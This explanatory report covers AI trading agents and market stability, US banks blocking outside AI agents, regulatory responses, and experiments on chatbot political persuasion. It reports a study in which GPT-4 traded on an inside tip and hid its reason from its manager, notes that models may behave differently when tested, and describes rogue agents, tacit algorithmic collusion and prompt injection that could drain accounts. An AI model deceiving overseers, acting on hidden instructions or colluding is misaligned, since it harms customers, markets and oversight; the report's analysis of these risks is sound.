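Herding agents move prices too far. Colluding agents may keep prices from moving far enough.

Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Each 1,000 shares they buy pushes the price up by $1, and they pay the final price for every share. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $4 a share, or $16,000 each. This is the competitive outcome, since neither can do better by changing only their own order. If both stop at 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. The people who sold to them are worse off, and the price is a worse guide to what the share is worth.

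The arrangement is fragile because a trader who cheats and buys 4,500 shares makes $20,250 and leaves the other with $13,500. Human cartels deal with cheating by agreeing on terms and punishing anyone who breaks them, and competition enforcement focuses on finding that agreement.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, tested whether learning programs need one. Their simulated market has a few informed speculators, who know the asset's value, and "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees the combined orders and sets the price. The economists replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of scores and, after every trade, updates the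 score for the order it has just placed:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right].$$

Here $s$ is the situation, including the previous price, $x$ is the size of the order and $\pi$ is the profit it made. $\alpha$ is the speed of learning and $\rho$ is the weight given to future profits in the next situation, $s'$. A program usually picks the order with the highest score, but early on it often picks at random to explore. The programs can't communicate, and the formula has no term for the other speculators.

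They still learned to hold back and make more than competitive profits, in two ways. The first resembles a cartel. Because each program takes the previous price into account, it can learn to place small orders after a normal price and large ones after a price that suggests someone else has traded too much. The large orders reduce everyone's profits, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works only if there is little noise trading and prices reflect information imperfectly, because otherwise the programs can't tell cheating from an ordinary price fluctuation.

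The other route, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial stupidity", needs no punishment. Suppose a program places a large order and, through bad luck, loses heavily. It gives large orders a low score and stops trying them, so the score is never corrected. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order until the score comes back down. Large orders produce the biggest chance losses, so programs that learn this way all drift towards small ones. This effect persists even when noise trading is heavy.

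A common measure of such collusion is

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}},$$

where $\pi^{N}$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^{M}$ the profit from perfect collusion. If the two traders above each made $17,500, $\Delta$ would be 0.75. In the simulations, collusion made prices less informative and could also make the market less liquid, meaning that people found it harder to trade without moving the price.

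The artificial-stupidity result is the harder one for regulators to deal with, because there is no conspiracy to find in the programs' code or messages. But the simulated market favors collusion, since it contains a small, fixed group of speculators that learn in the same way over a very long time. In a real market, another firm could notice that the price was too low and buy. LLM agents also don't fill in a table of scores from scratch, so they may behave quite differently. The experiment shows that collusion can happen without an agreement, but it doesn't estimate how often it would happen on an actual exchange.

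### When the buyers disappear

Much of a market's liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day and profit from the small gap between their two prices. Most now do this by computer. A typical program has limits on how many shares it may hold and how much it may lose. When prices fall quickly, its estimate of risk rises and it protects its owner, as it should, by offering to buy fewer shares, lowering its price or withdrawing altogether. The next seller finds fewer buyers and pushes the price down further, which brings other market makers closer to their own limits.

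Something like this happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its execution algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. As other automated trading firms withdrew from the market, a few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

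The algorithm followed one fixed rule, much like the pension fund's broker in the earlier example, and didn't need an LLM. A law that kept only AI agents off the exchange would have allowed it.

Agents could cause a similar withdrawal from banks. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years, which is safe because most customers leave their money where it is. An agent told to keep someone's savings safe and earning the best rate would move them whenever another bank looked safer or paid more. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that legitimate agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The FPC shares his concern about deposits, though some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts.

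### Goals that drift

An agent's goal can differ from its owner's. Suppose a fund wants to grow richer and tells an agent to raise its monthly returns. The agent discovers that it can do this by selling other investors insurance against a crash. The premiums raise the fund's returns each month, but when the crash comes, the fund loses more than it ever earned.

LLMs can also knowingly act against their owner's wishes. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to perform, then sent it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip although it knew that the company's management disapproved of insider trading, and it hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. GPT-4 is now a very old model and the scenario was artificial. But testing newer models doesn't settle the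 matter, because some behave differently in tests than in use. Breeden raised this problem at the end of her speech, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

Breeden also spoke of objectives that drift away from public policy. This is a different problem, since the agent's owner may be happy with the results. For example, an agent that makes more money in turbulent markets has an incentive to make them turbulent. Barr similarly warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets.

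One remedy Breeden wants to explore is building public objectives into the agents. For example, a designer might subtract a penalty from an agent's score whenever it sells into a falling market. But an agent with that penalty would sell later than its rivals and lose more, so a firm has little reason to add it unless every other firm has to. A voluntary code seems unlikely to solve this collective action problem.

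### What officials want done

The Bank's position has changed quickly. Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing* recounts that in 2024 Breeden saw no need yet to move away from rules that treat all technologies alike. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, discussed how AI models might threaten financial stability. In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that AI in markets posed no systemic risk at present, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

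The committee then accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden rejected the accusation in a letter that lawmakers published in April 2026, and pointed to the Bank's tests of herding (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). By June she argued that more sophisticated rules might be necessary because the existing ones "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) describes the speech as her first signal that AI needs rules of its own. In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

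Neither Breeden nor the FPC has called for exclusion, and Breeden is sceptical of even its mildest form, saying that having a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". An agent that placed one order a second during New York's six-and-a-half-hour trading day would need 23,400 approvals. At ten seconds each, these would take one person 65 hours. A firm could instead have someone approve the day's strategy, or only orders above a certain size, but the agent would then make most of the decisions.

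She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". The FPC wants safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give their agents. *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a newsletter by rationals that is highly critical of the Bank, reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, called for tighter safeguards in June. Business Quarter mentions 12 practices from the board for adopting AI responsibly, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. These all regulate how firms use AI, and none of the areas Business Quarter lists would keep agents out of markets.

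The officials have more urgent concerns than trading. Breeden said her most urgent concern was AI agents' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in banks' software. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of its market contacts, 87% named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, but the worries CNA lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a slump in those companies' earnings.

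### Could circuit breakers replace a ban?

In the Flash Crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the slide in futures, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges have since used longer pauses. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic alarmed investors.

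A circuit breaker is useful mainly because it responds to the price, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI. It works whether the panic is among agents, people or both. The pause in trading also gives people time to change an agent's instructions or switch it off.

If nobody intervenes during a trading halt, the agents may return with the same information and carry on selling. Traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it. Critics blamed this for the failure of China's halt rule, which closed the market on two of its first four days in January 2016 before regulators abandoned it. A halt in one market can also leave others exposed. In the Flash Crash, the worst prices for individual shares came after the pause in futures trading.

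A kill switch depends on someone's judgement. If it is to stop only AI agents, the exchange has to know which orders come from them, which again raises the problem of defining an AI agent. If it stops everyone, an official must decide within minutes whether faulty AI is to blame, whereas American regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of the Flash Crash. Breeden went no further than exploring the idea, as the headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* indicates, and she gave no details of who would press the switch or when.

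Neither device would do anything about collusion. In the example above, the price rises by $6 when it should have risen by $8, which would trigger neither of them. They would also miss the fund that sells insurance against a crash, because it would look healthy until the day it was ruined. Circuit breakers are therefore a plausible substitute for exclusion where the danger is a sudden collapse. For slower harms, regulators would need other measures, such as limits on how many firms may rely on one model, or regular searches of trading records for suspiciously cautious behaviour.

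Keeping AI out of markets could also make trading more expensive. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), studied the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automated price quotes in 2003, which made algorithmic trading easier. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, especially for large companies, so ordinary investors paid less to trade. This is good evidence against banning all algorithms. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, which didn't exist at the time, and cheap trading on a normal day doesn't guarantee that buyers will stay during a crash.

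At present a narrow ban would disrupt very little. Seers (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI, but Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In the Bank's own survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Among these 105 firms, 46% used agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. The survey covers finance as a whole, and the firms that replied may not be typical of the sector.

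Human traders don't expect agentic traders for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in this view, since agents could take their jobs. Breeden, who isn't a trader, thinks the use of agents could change quickly.

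## Can banks, brokers and regulators keep AI agents out?

Ordinary customers have adopted agents faster than professional traders have. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and it soon topped the app download charts. OpenAI released one called Dots a few weeks later. People use these agents for errands like cancelling subscriptions, and some have also given them their bank passwords. In October several of the largest US banks and brokers said they were keeping these agents out, though no law required them to.

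### What Axios and Reuters reported

On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that large banks had detected outside agents operating inside customers' accounts. Her unnamed sources said some agents had contacted call centres or had apparently tried to do things no customer had asked for. Usually, though, the customer had given the agent a password and permission to use it, which breaks most banks' rules.

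Two of Reuters' own sources confirmed that major banks were blocking outside agents, but not that agents had acted without instructions, according to the Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). That second claim still rests on what people told Axios. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that Axios neither counted the affected accounts nor identified any confirmed losses. Gulf News also found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

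Some of the alarm came from the word "unauthorized". Axios used it for access that the bank had not agreed to. A person in the banking industry told Reuters that nobody could call a transaction unauthorized if the customer had shared the password. The technology investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), similarly said that sharing a password might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack.

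The banks' statements were fairly cautious. Axios's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but the bank's spokesperson said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, said customers should not give their passwords to anyone. Hong (2026) recounts in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already announced on 13 October that the bank would keep outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them.

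The firms' policies differ more than the headlines implied. The table draws on *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (National Law Review, 2026) and *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

| Firm | Policy on outside agents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from customer accounts | Reading data such as balances, through a service like Plaid |
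| Citigroup | Does not let them log in or make transactions | Limited reading of data through certain providers |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to deposits until it has settled who is liable for payments | Still being worked out; the bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks logins it has not approved | Connections that Schwab controls and that cannot move money |
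| Wells Fargo | No general block | Customers may use agents at their own risk |

Wells Fargo's new terms, effective from 24 November 2026, treat every transaction an agent makes as authorised by the customer. JPMorgan has a similar clause, effective from January 2027, which treats a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does. JPMorgan would have little use for that clause if it expected its block to stop every agent.

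### Telling an agent from its owner

A password check shows a bank only that the visitor knows the password. National Law Review explains that an agent logging in this way has all the customer's permissions and no separate limits, and that the bank keeps no separate record of what the agent did. Asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message, doesn't help much, because the customer can pass the code to the agent.

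Banks can still catch some agents. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told a conference that the firm might see an agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week and that Schwab blocks it, but he did not say how (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). The usual clues include a connection from a data centre instead of a home, or a form filled in faster than anyone can type. An agent working in the customer's own browser on her own laptop leaves fewer clues.

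Fifty attempts a week is a tiny number for Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion of clients' assets. Wurster takes it as a sign that few clients want to hand their finances to an agent. He may be right, but Schwab can only count the agents it recognises, so the number would also be low if most agents were getting through undetected. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* cites a survey in which 35% of consumers would let an agent use their saved payment details, which would mean a lot of agents.

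A bank could make its detection stricter, at some cost to its human customers. Suppose that a bank receives 10 million logins a day, of which agents make 1,000. Its software recognises 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the people. The probability that a flagged visitor really is an agent is then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 1{,}000}{0.95 \times 1{,}000 + 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}000} \approx 0.09.$$

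The bank would turn away about 10,000 customers a day to stop 950 agents. These figures are invented, but any bank has the same problem when agents are rare among its visitors. It could give flagged visitors an extra test instead of locking them out, but a customer who wants her agent to get in can take the test for it.

A bank that recognises an agent may still not know whether it is doing what the customer wants. One bank executive told Axios that the bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue. For example, a customer might authorise an agent to review her spending without expecting it to close a savings account. The bank would not have consented to the use of the agent or to the closure.

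This affects who pays for mistakes. US law generally makes a bank refund most of an unauthorised electronic transfer if the customer reports it quickly. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The rule works fairly well when someone lends a relative a bank card. It is much less clear whether software counts as a person, or what happens if the software was following instructions inserted by a fraudster. Customers cannot sign away their rights under this law, so the banks' new terms may not fully protect the banks. *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reports that financial lawyers see conditions developing that could lead to litigation.

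Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would tell a company when a personal agent is acting for a customer. That could save banks much of the work of detecting agents. However, if a bank blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to hide theirs, so the bank has to offer something in return for disclosure.

### Read-only connections

Most banks offer or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not act on it. Typically, the customer logs in with the bank itself and chooses what to share, and the bank then issues a digital key that opens only that information. The bank can see when someone uses the key and can cancel it without changing the customer's password. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already get their data from banks with read-only permission, and Citi allows agents similar access through certain approved providers.

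Schwab is building its own connections with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. As IBTimes UK notes, the read-only restriction comes from the permissions Schwab sets, not from MCP, so the firm could loosen it later without changing the technology.

Read-only access gives good protection against theft by prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, warned in November that such an attack could empty a customer's account. It argued that agents should not yet have access to financial accounts, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. A read-only agent that followed the hidden instructions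 might still reveal what the customer earns and where she shops, but it could not send her money to anyone.

Requiring a person to make the transfer gives much less protection against a bank run. An agent that can see a balance can still tell its owner to move the money, and she can do so in a minute with the bank's app. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023 without AI agents. If many agents gave the same warning on the same afternoon, the requirement might slow the run a little.

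An agent with a customer's card details can also spend her money without logging in to her bank. American Express already has an authorised connection with Muse, and Sacks recommends this connection as a model because users can limit or revoke it. Read-only access doesn't let an agent pay bills, so a customer who wants that service still has a reason to hand over her password.

Schwab's rule is also less strict about trading than about withdrawals. Wurster told analysts that clients already trade through LLMs and that this is growing, but that agents may not move money. *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a limited pilot in which traders connect one AI model to the firm's systems. Schwab has limited financial advisers who use Anthropic's Claude to read-only access. A ban on withdrawals protects customers' savings from theft, but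 it doesn't prevent herding, because agents can still all sell the same share.

### The banks' interest in idle deposits

Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. The average US checking account pays about 0.1% interest, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year when it could earn at least $330. Many people never get around to switching, but agents could do it for them.

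Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this possibility an "agentic bank run". JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, or 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings, according to Albu.

That figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because households and companies need some of this money for bills and wages, and an agent would have to leave it in their current accounts. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reports that Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the fear "completely overdone" because customers can already move to a better rate online in no time. But people have had that option for years and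 have still left $1.6 trillion earning nothing, whereas an agent doesn't put off moving the money.

JPMorgan's other plans suggest that it does not object to AI moving customers' money in general. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) describes a pilot of Smart Cash, the bank's own tool, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves funds to maximise what they earn. The bank may allow its own tool and block others simply because it can test and monitor its own. But it can also decide which accounts its tool considers, and an outside agent might well choose a rival's.

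JPMorgan had a similar dispute in 2025 with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. The bank complained that most requests for data did not come from customers making transactions. PYMNTS reports that the two sides eventually agreed on paid access. A fee was enough to resolve the dispute, though the bank's complaint about traffic may have been sincere.

Banks can profit from the restrictions and still have real security concerns. Regulators, who don't profit from cheap deposits, have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu. A rapid loss of deposits would also hurt people other than the banks' shareholders. Once agents can connect safely, though, a bank that lets them pay the electricity bill but not move savings to a competitor will struggle to justify the difference on security grounds.

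### Robinhood and the approval button

Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors, made the opposite choice. In May 2026 it announced that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make purchases with a credit card (Robinhood, 2026). By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were making nearly 30 million "tool queries" a day, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). That is about 200 per account, but a query may only be a request for a share price. Finder cites a higher count of about 200,000 customers, whose agents had generated $1.6 billion of trading, or roughly $8,000 per customer.

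The agent trades from a separate account that the customer funds, which limits how much of her money it can reach. At first it could only buy shares and sell those it had bought. Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrencies, although an agent is still not allowed to transfer cryptocurrency out. A planned feature would let agents research and trade continuously.

Robinhood customers decide how closely to supervise their agents. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers approve each trade by default. But Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent told to act without asking can place trades without confirmation, and that the customer is responsible for them. Under the company's May announcement, customers had to opt in if they wanted to approve each card purchase. According to Finder, Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the outside agents.

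Some European brokers that work with AI agents still require customers to approve each order. This is more practical than it would be for a professional trading desk, because a customer whose agent suggests three trades a week can consider each one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without proper checking, may still lead her to click "yes" out of habit, but she has a chance to notice a mistake such as an extra zero in an order.

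EU law already comes close to requiring human approval for payments. Since 2019 customers have had to confirm most online payments with a proof of identity tied to the amount and the recipient, with exceptions for small sums and trusted payees. An agent can prepare such a payment, but its owner is supposed to confirm it. EU law also requires licensed companies that connect to a customer's account to identify themselves to the bank, so they may not pose as the customer.

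Robinhood has a financial interest in whether agents trade. It charges no commission on shares and earns money when trading firms pay it for customers' orders. Customers' trading brought in most of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Information. An agent running around the clock could place many more orders than its owner would. Those orders might each be worth less, however, because trading firms pay according to what they expect to earn from them, and they might earn less by trading against a well-informed agent.

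Smaller US banks have begun to give agents access to accounts, Yang reported in November in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. These banks presumably have fewer idle deposits to lose and more customers to gain. Most firms' policies on agents match their commercial interests, so the policies are weak evidence of how dangerous agents are. Customers can also move to a bank that allows their agents, so a block by a few large banks cannot keep agents out of banking as a whole.

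### What regulators have tried

A regulator could bind every firm at once, but US regulators have moved away from new rules in this area. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics". It covered technology that brokers and investment advisers use to influence investors, such as an app that learns which notification will make someone trade. Firms would have had to examine each such technology for conflicts of interest, and eliminate any conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's or neutralise its effect. Telling the investor about the conflict would not have been enough.

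Two of the SEC's five commissioners voted against the proposal, and trade groups for brokers and fund managers opposed it. They objected that the definition of the technology was far too broad. It covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function" that predicts or guides investment behaviour, which could include a spreadsheet. They also objected that telling clients about a conflict of interest would no longer be enough, as it has long been for many conflicts. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, under new leadership, along with 13 others.

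The rule would not have excluded AI. It applied to technology that the firm used, so it would probably have missed an outside agent that a customer chose herself. It might have applied to Robinhood's own assistant, Robinhood Agents, which analyses markets and can trade automatically. Robinhood would then have had to show that the assistant did not encourage trades in order to make the company money. Existing rules address other problems. For example, brokers must screen orders for size and credit before they reach an exchange, which stops an agent from ordering a million shares by mistake but not from trading too often.

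Lawmakers questioned the SEC about AI again in 2026. In November, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant Treasury secretary, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer, and what should happen if agents caused a bank run. She called the first question "incredibly timely" and declined to take a position, FedScoop reports. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the House Financial Services Committee that AI developers should be liable for what they build. If courts or Congress agreed, companies like Meta could bear part of the cost that banks are now shifting to their customers.

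Banks are also waiting for a revised rule on open banking, the sharing of account data with other companies at the customer's request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued the original rule in October 2024, requiring banks to share the data free with third parties the customer had authorised. Bank trade groups sued, and a court blocked enforcement. The bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. According to National Law Review, the open issues include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. A rule that counted AI agents as representatives would give them lawful access to account data. If it also allowed fees, it could give banks a reason to welcome them.

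The chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US futures markets, has spoken of "know your agent". The phrase adapts "know your customer", the principle that financial firms must verify who their clients are. Firms would have to find out who owns an agent and what the owner has allowed it to do. An agent might carry a digital certificate stating, for example, that it belongs to a particular customer and may spend up to $500 a day. A firm could check the certificate before accepting an order, and a regulator could trace the order afterwards. Firms could then admit some agents and exclude others, but only among those that present a certificate, because an agent that logs in with its owner's password would still look like its owner.

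India has gone further in identifying automated orders. Rules issued by the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) in February 2025 require algorithmic orders from small investors to carry an identifier from the exchange. If users cannot see how an algorithm works, its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a report explaining the algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again.

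Strategies that rewrite themselves fit badly into such a system, and SEBI is now planning guidelines for them. A program that learns from each day's trading might need a new registration every day. Its provider could freeze it between registrations, but the program would then lose much of the benefit of learning. SEBI could instead approve the method of learning and limit what the program may do, such as how much it can buy in a day, but SEBI would then not know in advance what strategy the program would use. LLM agents are even harder to fit in, because a news story or a new sentence in an agent's instructions can change how it trades while the model stays the same.

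## How strongly can AI sway voters?

Nobody can observe a chatbot's effect on a vote the way an exchange can observe a trading agent's effect on a price, because ballots are secret and voters hear from many other people before voting. The evidence on AI and voters therefore comes mostly from experiments in which people state an opinion, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then state their opinion again.

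### Chatbots and candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, puts the average effect at 2–3 points on a 100-point scale of support. People who initially opposed the model's candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later.

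The researchers repeated the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, they also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day.

| Election | Chatbot argued for | Rise in stated votes for that candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
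| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures make the effect look larger than it is, because they compare people whose chatbot argued for a candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival, and so include shifts in both directions. Comparing the same people before and after the conversation gives 2.1 points for Harris and 5.0 for Carney. The US result also comes from an analysis that Lin and colleagues had not planned in advance.

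The smaller American effects make sense, since most voters already knew what they thought of Trump. In a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached double digits, probably because people had weaker opinions on the subject.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a preprint later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI persuasive. They had 19 LLMs argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, in conversations averaging nine minutes. The typical set-up moved people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

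Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to the individual voter, which had worried people most, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. Similarly, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Argyle and colleagues also saw no clear gain from conversation, but Hackenburg's team, using a much larger sample, found it 41–52% more persuasive than a written message.

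Training models to persuade increased their effect more than tailoring messages to each person. In one method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so a rule that applied only to the large AI companies would still leave persuasive models available to anyone.

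Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, and less so when told to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told a newer GPT-4o to argue from information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. However, the false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots persuasive, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

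### Against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows that a chatbot is more persuasive than a good human campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations, with cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the most persuasive people.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
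| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 people tested had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

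The AI's lead came from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Canvassers don't have to type, so the result may not apply to speech, which the experiments didn't test.

In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence. Although AI clearly outperformed trained people, the result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. They were predicting what AI could get people to do against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against the donor's interests.

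When the team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

### Correcting false beliefs

AI can also use large numbers of facts to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk to 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Few other methods persuade such people at all. A broad ban on political conversation with AI would also prevent this use.

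It isn't a reliable defence, though. Costello and others have since found that LLMs can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In the 2026 experiments, people who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT corrected fewer of people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Voters who most distrust AI companies may therefore benefit least.

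### From a scale to a ballot

Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on an attitude scale still opposes the policy and will probably vote as before, so a shift of ten points doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Some did in the 2026 experiments, though. After talking to AI, 48% of those who began as opponents ended up in favour, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Even so, answering a survey question about a policy is very different from choosing between parties.

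The researchers also paid the participants to take part, whereas voters at home can ignore an AI's message, and most do. In the study of candidates, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), yet their views still shifted.

Vargiu and Nai estimate that campaign advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in US general elections was zero. The experiments took place during real campaigns, when people have other things to do and the other side is advertising too.

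To see what this means for a chatbot, suppose that a campaign invites voters to talk to one by text message. The votes it gains are roughly

$$V = N \times r \times e \times d,$$

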